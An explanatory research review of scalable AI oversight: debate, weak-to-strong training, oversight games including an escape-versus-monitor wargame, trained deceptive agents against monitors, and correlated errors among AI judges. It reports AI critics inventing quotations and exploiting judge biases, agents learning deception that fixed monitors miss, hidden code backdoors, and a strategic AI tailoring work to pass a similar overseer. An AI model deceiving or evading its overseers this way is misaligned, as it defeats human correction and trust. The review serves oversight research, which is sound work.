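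*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a similar gain of 4 points in judge accuracy from training debaters against copies of themselves. The training did not require correct answers as a signal. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

The Google DeepMind experiment described in the previous section went further by using reinforcement learning on a much more capable model while the judge stayed fixed. With a trained critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, two points higher than with the judge alone, and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with an exact answer checker gave 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between judge-only training and the checker. For developers who cannot tell when to stop training, the longer plateau matters more than the two extra points.

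The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. It earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the other side had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

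Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, saw this happen with a smaller model and a weak judge. In a version with two turns each, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then condemn it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Even so, the share of proposed solutions that were correct kept rising, apparently because a correct solution was still more likely to be accepted than an incorrect one. A judge like this can still provide a useful training signal, but its verdict on any particular solution is unreliable. The result comes from one training run per set-up.

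### People as judges

Recent experiments with people support debate, but the effects are smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone consultant left it roughly unchanged. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so debate helped judges recover from their false beliefs, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

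Results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers did not assign them a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

In these debates, neither side had been looking for weaknesses in human judgement. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) added a search for such weaknesses. 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a particular trick, such as legal-sounding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

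The tricks moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average (with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used them. The study was too small to tell which tricks worked. The researchers selected the tricks by testing them on AI judges and then used them on people, which resembles a transfer attack on an image classifier. Their search was very short, and training could run a much longer one. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but the debate would then depend even more on the debaters being evenly matched.

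People resist false claims less well when no opponent argues against them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones if the person was not confident beforehand. The truth also had a smaller advantage when a language model was arguing than when a person was. The researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend in debates, so the presence of a capable opponent who can point out errors matters a great deal.

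### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong training takes a different approach. It leaves the supervisor as it is and relies on the strong model to learn more than the supervisor can teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models related to GPT-4:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, for example whether a film review is positive. This is the weak supervisor.
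2. Have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Train a large model, the student, on these labels, including the wrong ones.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

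On a range of language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to favour confident predictions. This is probably because a large model has already learned much of what the task requires in its earlier training, so even imperfect labels are enough to bring out that ability. The method worked much less well for training reward models, the task closest to oversight.

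The supervisor writes all its labels before the student's training begins and never sees the student's answers, so the student cannot earn a better score with answers that merely look right to the supervisor. The student can copy the supervisor's errors or get hard questions wrong, but its training does not search for the supervisor's blind spots, whereas reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts does. A high PGR shows that weak labels can bring out abilities that a cooperative model already has. The experiments did not include a strategic student, which could copy the supervisor's errors on purpose to hide what it knows, or answer honestly only where it expects a check.

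Burns and colleagues point out two other ways their set-up may be too easy. Future models may be very good at predicting what human supervisors will say, which would make them more likely to imitate human errors. Today's models were also trained on a lot of text by people who can do these tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

In a newer approach, the weak model only comments on the strong model's work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The table shows accuracy with one attempt per question.

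| Test | Strong model alone | After a weak model's critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The weak model solved only 40% of the mathematics problems by itself, but its comments still seemed to help. The gain was only two more problems out of 60. The comparison also does not show how much the strong model would have improved by revising its answers without any critique.

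Critiques could also do harm. With four attempts per question on GPQA Diamond, the strong model got at least one right answer 74.8% of the time without critiques and 68.2% of the time with critiques deliberately selected to be bad. When Jin and colleagues later trained the strong model with critiques, they kept only those that led to a correct revised answer, which requires a way to recognise correct answers. The strong model was also free to ignore the critiques. The method can help a model that is trying to do well, but it was not designed to detect when a model isn't trying.

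### Checking a model that is usually right

Overseers can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and asked them to check its answers. In the first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

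In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on what to check. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the original benefit may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy helps only while people know things the model does not, so the benefit should shrink as models improve. A protocol that seems to scale well should therefore also have to outperform simply trusting the model.

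### Who was trying to mislead the overseer

The table sorts these results by who argued for the wrong verdict, how the researchers made that side persuasive, and whether someone always argued against it.

| Study | Who argued for the wrong verdict | How that side became persuasive | Was there always someone on the right side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debater with the wrong answer | Prompts, best of 16 drafts in the main results | Yes, in debate |
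| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Debater with the wrong answer | Prompts, best of 4 drafts in the main results | Yes, in debate |
| Elasky and colleagues | Any model that was mistaken | Prompts | No, the critic could agree with a wrong solution |
| Radhakrishnan | Debater with the wrong answer | Reinforcement learning | Yes, but neither side could reply |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Debater with the wrong answer | Training against copies of itself | Yes |
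| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, and Wells and colleagues | Author of a wrong solution, or critic of a right one | Reinforcement learning | No, the critic was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, but it could still agree with a wrong one |
| Carro and colleagues | Debater with the false statement | Prompts | Yes, in debate |
| Liu and colleagues | Debater who accused an innocent suspect | Prompts, with tricks tested on AI judges | Yes |
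| Burns and colleagues and Jin and colleagues | Nobody | No attempt to persuade | No debate took place |
| Recchia and colleagues | Nobody, except when asked to argue for both answers | Prompts | Only for people who read both arguments |

A debater can argue for the correct answer dishonestly. For example, a critic might attack a wrong solution with an invented quotation, and if the judge believes the quotation, training rewards the critic for inventing it.

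In the debates with assigned answers, the researchers made sure that one side defended the right answer. Developers can do the same when a question has two known candidate answers, one of which is correct. With an open-ended task, such as reviewing a large program for hidden flaws, nobody can assign the right answer in advance, so the critic has to both find the flaw and report it. Debate training encourages this because the critic wins if the solution is rejected, but this assumes that the critic tries to win.

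Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of bad intent in their 2026 experiment. They instructed the model to give wrong answers when solving problems. In some runs, they also instructed it to mislead the judge when acting as the critic. Training soon overrode the first instruction, and the model became about as accurate as usual. But with a weakened judge, the misleading critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it. They did not test a model that had learned to mislead through earlier training, and such learned behavior may be harder to undo than an instruction in a prompt. In 2023, Radhakrishnan had already listed testing debate against scheming models as a next step.

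## Four oversight games between a guard and an opponent

Debate experiments have usually compared only a few judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested about 15 language models on both sides of four games in which a guard tries to catch or contain an opponent. In three of the games, guards gained more from general ability than opponents did. But the researchers only told the opponents to win and did not train them to, and a 2026 experiment shows that training can make an opponent much harder to catch.

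### Ratings and the chance of winning

Each guard model played against each opponent model many times. Engels and colleagues turned the win rates into Elo ratings, which gave every model one rating as a guard and another as an opponent in each game. The ratings predict the result of a match:

chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the guard's. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. A guard 400 points behind wins with probability 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%, and one 400 points ahead wins 90.9% of the time.

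Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. These are also Elo ratings, but a 400-point lead in them may correspond to a lead of more or less than 400 points in a particular game. They acknowledge that the Arena ratings partly measure what people like rather than how capable a model is.

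### Two plateaus and a slope

They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general ability, g, as follows:

- **Up to a level g₁,** the model cannot play properly and its rating stays on a low plateau, like a toddler's at chess.
- **Between g₁ and g₂,** the rating rises in a straight line and equals the low plateau plus α × (g − g₁).
- **From g₂ upwards,** the model plays as well as the game allows and its rating stays on a high plateau. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

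The slope α is the number of game points a model gains per point of general ability. This is a simplification, because real gains may not follow a straight line.

Engels and colleagues first tried the idea on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted curve, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. The fit was worse for weaker models.

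The two slopes determine what happens when guards and opponents improve together. Suppose the two sides start evenly matched, and the guard's slope is 1 while the opponent's is 0.5. If both models gain 200 points of general ability, the guard gains 200 game points and the opponent 100, so the guard's chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. If the slopes are swapped, it falls to 36%.

If only the overseen model improves, the guard's slope does not matter. An opponent slope of 0.5 would again lower the guard's chance to 36%, but a slope of zero would leave it at 50% no matter how capable the opponent became. That would be very good news for oversight, if it held for opponents that were really trying to win.

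### Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames

In Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia, and the other five are villagers, the guards in this game, who try to find out who it is. The Mafia eliminates a player every night, and every day all players discuss and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers lose on their second wrong vote, because the Mafia then faces only one villager. Both sides' ratings rose roughly in a straight line with the models' general ability, but the guards' rose more steeply. Engels and colleagues conclude that general ability helps models more with detecting deception than with deceiving.

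Other studies of such games give less reason for optimism. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) used a smaller version of Mafia and found no uniform advantage for larger models. Grok 3 Mini, a lightweight model, had 85.7% detection accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4, then a frontier model, had 50.6%, which is consistent with random voting. *WOLF* (2025), which uses the similar game Werewolf, reviews earlier experiments in which language models lied convincingly but detected lies poorly.

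In Debate, the judge is the guard and the two debaters are the opponents. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' rating stayed flat as they became more capable. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither side improved much. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' rating to stay flat, because a stronger model argues better for the wrong answer but its copy also argues better for the right one. This reasoning holds only if the debaters oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

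In Backdoor Code, the opponent must hide a flaw in a short program. It wins if the program still passes its usual tests, the flaw works and the guard does not flag the program. Even the strongest opponents did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. But the opponents' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the guards' hardly rose. If both trends continue, future models will be better at hiding flaws than at finding them, which Engels and colleagues call concerning.

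Wargames is set at a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. The opponent plays the company's AI, which tries to escape, and the guard plays the monitor that has to stop it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the events and decides after five rounds whether the AI has escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games. The guards' ratings rose with general ability, while the opponents' stayed mostly constant. A blog post on the same work, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes the opponents as improving too, but more slowly and less consistently than the guards. The data are evidently too noisy to show whether the opponents' ratings stayed flat or rose slightly.

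Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the guard starts with an advantage and gains more from general ability than the opponent does.

### Why a chain of overseers can fail

Some plans for controlling very capable AI rely on repeating such oversight. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on up to the most capable model. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

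Adding steps makes each step easier, because the overseer and the overseen model are closer in ability, but it also adds more chances to fail. The next table applies the formula to an invented game. In it, both slopes are 1, a guard leads an opponent of equal general ability by 400 game points, and the target model is 400 points more capable than the first guard.

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance that a given step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
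|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 points | 89% | 31% |

With four steps, the overall chance is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 52%, even though each step will probably succeed. Two steps are better than one here, but ten are much worse. If the guard and the opponent were equally capable, a single step would succeed 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%. Extra steps therefore help only when the game already favours the guard.

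Engels and colleagues made the same calculation for their four games, using the fitted lines and the best number of steps. The last column below gives the estimated chance of success when the target model is 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

| Game | Guard's slope | Opponent's slope | Success of repeated oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Steeper than the opponent's | Rising | 13.5% |
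| Debate | Rising | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rising | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate and Wargames have similar slopes but very different success rates, so favourable slopes are not enough for successful oversight. An earlier version of the work reports that escapes were common in Wargames, so guards there started from a poor position. The success rate for Debate should also be compared with chance. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in one debate, and right in both of two debates a quarter of the time.

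The estimates fall further for larger gaps and, according to the blog post, are close to zero at around 1,000 points. All of these figures are extrapolations, though. The models listed in the post have general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so no guard faced an opponent 400 points above it.

The researchers also played only single steps and assumed the steps were independent. In a real chain, an error at one step could change the chance of errors at later steps. A real chain would also require the losing model to be fit to serve as the next guard, which winning one game doesn't establish. Engels and colleagues explicitly leave open whether scalable oversight will work in practice, since this depends on the slopes for the methods developers actually plan to use.

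### Were the opponents really trying?

The opponents in all four games were ordinary models that followed a prompt. Engels and colleagues could not feasibly train them to deceive because many of the models are proprietary. They acknowledge that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

The Wargames transcripts support this concern. The researchers defined eight broad strategies and had the narrator model rate how much each opponent used them. Weak and strong models received roughly the same ratings across the strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not win more often. Changing the rules to give capable opponents more of an advantage made little difference. The narrator may also limit stronger opponents, because a cleverer plan gains nothing if the narrator cannot distinguish it from a simpler one.

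In Backdoor Code, the opponent slope is steep because more capable models produced working flaws more often. Once a flaw worked, they were no better at getting it past the guard. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a weak model's attempts work 20% of the time, a strong model's work 60% of the time, and guards miss half of the working ones in both cases. The success rate then rises from 10% to 30%, a gain of about 235 Elo points, although neither model is better at concealment. When nearly every attempt works, these gains stop and the slope depends on concealment, which training might improve much more than prompting did.

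The guards also relied only on prompts, so their nearly flat slope in Backdoor Code could be misleading too. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task that a 20-line program could solve perfectly. Their average accuracy was 60.9%, and the study detected no link between a model's shortfall and its general capability, though a sample of nine models can rule out only a strong link. Telling the models what to compare raised their accuracy to almost 100%. A guard may therefore have an ability that its instructions don't bring out.

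A flat opponent slope can have several causes. The game may cancel out the opponent's skill, as Debate does when the debaters are evenly matched. The opponent may already be playing as well as the rules allow. Or the opponent may have missed better strategies because nobody made it look for them. Only the first two would be reassuring, and we can't rule out the third from results with prompted opponents. Many defences for image classifiers similarly looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

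An experiment to separate these explanations could go like this:

1. Choose a family of open models in several sizes and measure how often each one beats a fixed guard when it only has a prompt.
2. Train each model with reinforcement learning on its wins against that guard, using the same number of games for every size.
3. Measure the opponent slope again at several points during the training.
4. Train the guard against the improved opponents, freeze it, and train new opponents against it.

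If training hardly helped opponents of any size, the guard's advantage would probably come from the game itself. If training helped large models most, the original slope would have been flat because the opponents were not optimised enough. If it helped all sizes equally, the slope would still be flat, but the guard would win less often than the original results suggested.

### Trained opponents in 2026

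Later work addresses parts of this question. *Thinking Out Loud* draws on the framework of Engels and colleagues to study deception in negotiations between models of unequal ability. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the experiment above in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, because they trained the opponent and compared fixed guards with guards that also learned.

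In their tasks, an AI agent can earn more reward by cheating. In one, it answers questions with a search tool but can also look up the correct answers, which is forbidden. In another, it plays a professional who has made a mistake or is pursuing a hidden goal, and a user asks about it. A monitor reads everything the agent did and writes an accusation if it finds deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the accusation against the record, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The table shows the results for an agent with 8 billion parameters.

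| Monitor during the agent's training | Deception in role-play | Use of the forbidden answers | Correct answers without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed, gives only a verdict | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% |
| Fixed, writes accusations | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| Trained with the agent, 8 billion parameters | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Trained with the agent, 3 billion parameters | 5.6% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

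With the fixed verdict monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues explain that a fixed monitor catches simple deception, but once more elaborate deception goes undetected, training reinforces it until it dominates the agent's behaviour.

These results do not establish a trend with model size. Li and colleagues tested only two sizes from the same model family, and the two measures moved in opposite directions. With the fixed monitor that writes accusations, moving from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters raised deception in role-play from 22.4% to 96.6% but lowered the use of forbidden answers from 97.3% to 24.8%. The monitor changed along with the agent, and the role-play figures have wide error margins.

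In the last two rows of the table, a monitor that kept learning nearly eliminated deception, even when it was much smaller than the agent. But this depended on a reliable verifier. When Li and colleagues removed a simple check that the quoted evidence really appears in the record, the verifier approved about half of the unfounded accusations, and the agent used the forbidden answers almost every time. An agent that loses reward whether or not it cheats has little reason to stop. Forbidden tool use also leaves a clear trace, which many kinds of deception do not. The table shows how each monitor did only against the agent it had trained with. A tougher test would be to freeze the trained monitor and train a new agent against it, which is how Tseng and colleagues beat the repaired versions of KataGo.

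Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, measured a trend across trained models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their guard is a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. It flags suspicious answers for a careful labeller, while a careless labeller handles the rest. Both labellers are simulated, and the careless one prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A reward model learns from these labels and then trains the language model, so lies that the detector misses tend to receive more reward than honest answers.

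Larger models still ended up more honest. When the detector was set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

Part of this favourable slope seems to come from the models' honesty before reinforcement learning. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models learned the careless labeller's preference for undetected lies more strongly, which would push models towards deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this was offset because larger models started out less deceptive and a penalty kept every model close to its starting point. They note that very aggressive training might move models further from that point. A capable model that started out deceptive, or that training changed more, might therefore not follow the same trend.

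The detector also raised many more false alarms when its training data differed from the task. For Qwen3 models, a detector trained on other data and set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of honest answers.

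## What AI oversight shares with image classification and where a strategic AI differs

The table compares the eight cases with the situation that matters most for oversight, in which a strategic AI does the work and another AI checks it.

| Case | Who attacks | Feedback | Attempts | Does the attacker improve with scale? | Can people check the errors? | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
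| ImageNet classifiers | A search algorithm | Gradients | Unlimited | No | Yes | A wrong label |
| New photographs and corruptions | Nobody | None | None | No attacker | Yes | A wrong label |
| CIFAR-10 defences | A search algorithm that researchers adapt | Gradients | Unlimited | No, but researchers improve it | Yes, apart from some invalid pictures | A wrong label |
| Go programs | A trained network | KataGo's outputs and the results of games | About a million games | Yes, with more training | Yes, by the rules of Go | A lost game |
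| Language-model classifiers | Algorithms, templates or another language model | Gradients or outputs | Many per text | Only if it is a language model | Mostly | A wrong verdict |
| Reward models and AI judges | The training process | A score for every answer | Thousands or more | Unclear | Only with known answers or a better judge | A bad answer that training may reinforce |
| Debate and weak-to-strong training | A debater on the wrong side, or nobody | Usually none | Usually one debate per question | Yes, in debate | Yes, with known answers | A wrong verdict |
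| Oversight games | A language model told to win | Usually none | One per game | In some games | Yes, by the rules of the game | A lost game |
| A strategic AI at work | The overseen model | Perhaps only whether an output passed | Few, if failures have consequences | Yes | Often not | Anything from nothing to a catastrophe |

None of the eight cases matches the last row in every column. Reward models come closest on feedback and number of attempts, but their attacker is a training process, which has no plan. Debates and oversight games have an attacker that can plan, but it usually gets one attempt and learns nothing from it. In all eight cases somebody could tell when the system was wrong, because its failures could not have been measured otherwise.

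### What carries over from images

Average accuracy is at best a rough guide to the errors an attacker can find by searching for them. This applies to text and code as much as to images, because a system can have high average accuracy and still fail on rare inputs.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues that worst-case testing is useful even to people who expect no malicious attacker. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users cannot do it, the model should not deceive them by accident either. But this argument depends on how thoroughly the attacker searched. A team that tries for two weeks and fails has searched far less than a training run that scores millions of outputs, so its failure is weak evidence about what training might find.

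Weak attackers make a defence look stronger than it is. Testing AI oversight against an opponent that has only been given a prompt is like testing CIFAR-10 defences with the standard attacks that made many of them look strong.

Researchers misjudged one defence after another for image classifiers, even though these are comparatively easy to test. Carlini points out that anyone who can train a classifier can also attack it, because the method that adjusts the parameters to lower the loss can also adjust the picture to raise it. This method finds errors automatically, whereas people have to hunt for bugs in ordinary compiled software one by one.

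Language models lack most of these advantages. Nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even such a formula would be a poor guide for an automated search, which works best on a score that improves gradually. Text also changes in whole tokens, so the usual gradient method does not apply directly. Researchers instead search for prompts that make the model begin its answer with agreement. When that search fails, a differently worded request may still succeed.

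Carlini therefore expects papers to claim robustness without defining it, in ways nobody can check. The same obstacles slow attackers, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a tester has to rule out every successful attack. Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that do not require fully solving adversarial examples. Building an overseer that can judge any text a capable model might write probably does require that. Building one that checks short answers in a fixed format, from a model with few attempts, may not.

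### An attacker that grows with the models

The fast gradient sign method uses the same few lines of arithmetic against AlexNet and the newer NASNet, whereas a strategic AI gains from the same advances as its overseer. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave treats a fixed balance between attack and defence as a natural starting assumption, because progress in machine learning tends to help both. The systems of 2040 are unlikely to fall to attacks from 2020, but much more likely to fall to attacks invented in between.

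The balance between attackers and defenders can shift. Gleave gives the example of cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades. Codebreakers had broken the 1975 Data Encryption Standard by 1999, largely because its keys were short, but its 2001 successor is still considered secure in practice. Cipher designers had an unusual advantage, however, because each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key while adding almost no work for the defender. In the experiments with language-model classifiers, attackers could offset a defender's added effort with a smaller increase in their own.

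An attacker that becomes more capable also makes trends in oversight harder to interpret. If an overseer catches 80% of last year's hidden flaws and its successor catches 95% of the same flaws, the successor is better at finding those flaws, but this year's model may hide its flaws differently. A useful trend would come from testing each new overseer against an equally new opponent trained to beat it.

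### No limit on what an output may look like

In image research, the perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change a picture. The picture stays recognisable, so the right label stays the same, and the defender knows which changes to train against. An overseen model has no comparable limit. To get bad code past a reviewer, it can choose a different algorithm, spread a flaw over several files or write a misleading explanation.

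Attacks on images need not be limited to small changes either. An attacker can rotate an image, stick a patch on an object or search a collection of real photographs for one that fools the classifier. In a 2023 essay, Gleave reported conflicts between robustness to different kinds of attack and knew of no effective defence against unrestricted attacks outside toy problems. Later work on ImageNet is encouraging, because training against one kind of small change also improved robustness to others, but extending this to arbitrary code or arguments is a much larger step.

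### Errors that nobody notices

An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so anyone can see that the classifier failed. But when a reviewer approves code with a well-hidden flaw, the approval looks like any correct approval. If an overseer catches 50 bad outputs one year and 20 the next, the drop could mean either that the overseen model behaves better or that it has become better at getting bad outputs past the overseer.

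Adding a second overseer might let us estimate how many bad outputs were missed, much as biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two samples. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs and two overseers each catch 80. If their misses are independent, 64 of their catches overlap. The estimate is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, the correct total. Together the overseers caught 96, so they missed four.

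Now suppose the two overseers tend to miss the same outputs, and both catch the same 76. The estimate becomes 80 × 80 / 76, or about 84. Together they have caught 84, so they appear to have caught everything, although they missed 16 bad outputs.

Missing labels also make repairs difficult. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go both worked because someone knew the right answer for every attack. Developers cannot train an overseer on failures that nobody has found. Gleave warns that even when people can inspect a system, they could easily overlook a subtle or rare exploit, such as one disguised circuit in a large network.

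### Overseers that make the same mistakes

A gradient attack doesn't classify images itself, so it has no classification errors to share with the classifier it targets. An AI overseer, however, may have learned from similar data and by similar methods to the model it checks. If the two have the same blind spots, the overseer will miss the mistakes those blind spots cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this in 130 language models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement reveals little. Their measure therefore subtracts chance:

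similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every answer. When Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, the models in the more accurate groups were more similar to one another. Models were only slightly more similar on the hardest questions than on the rest, so difficulty does not explain the trend.

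*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern using a simpler measure. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

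Models can be expected to agree on some wrong answers, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Even so, similarity between models has a measurable effect on oversight. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without a list of correct answers. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged.

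Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, strong students also gained more from a weak supervisor when its errors were less similar to their own. Both results are correlations. To establish the cause, Goel and colleagues would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good one. Their evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the open-ended work that most needs oversight.

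### What a panel of judges adds

Developers might hope to solve this with several overseers from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. A standard formula converts n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

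effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if their errors had been independent.

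Errors seem to be even more correlated among the most accurate judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for reward models and judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
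| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

If two models have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation r, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is e + r(1 − e). With e = 8% and r = 0.56, this is about 60%. A judge that makes few errors overall could therefore miss most of the errors that a similar model makes.

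Wrong labels in the test may account for part of this shared error. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that two judges each make genuine errors on 3% of pairs, independently of each other. Both will appear about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59, because both are marked wrong for the same correct verdicts. Hossain and colleagues flipped labels at random to check for such effects and found little change, but they used ten open-weight judges, whose many genuine errors would hide the effect of a few wrong labels. On a second dataset, about safety, the three frontier judges were 71% accurate with a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels alone could explain that only if roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong, so some of the shared error is probably real.

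Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent (last row of the table), but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best judges. A panel of the best judges suits a developer who mainly wants fewer ordinary mistakes, though a mixed panel may be harder to fool with a single trick.

Even then, the correlation doesn't fully capture how reliable the majority is. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. An attacker also needs to fool only a majority of the judges, and may do so with tricks that never cause errors on ordinary inputs.

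A strategic AI that resembles its overseer, and so shares some of its errors, can also use its own judgement as a stand-in for the overseer's and submit only work that it would approve itself. This is equivalent to a transfer attack on an image classifier, and it requires no trial attempts on the real overseer.

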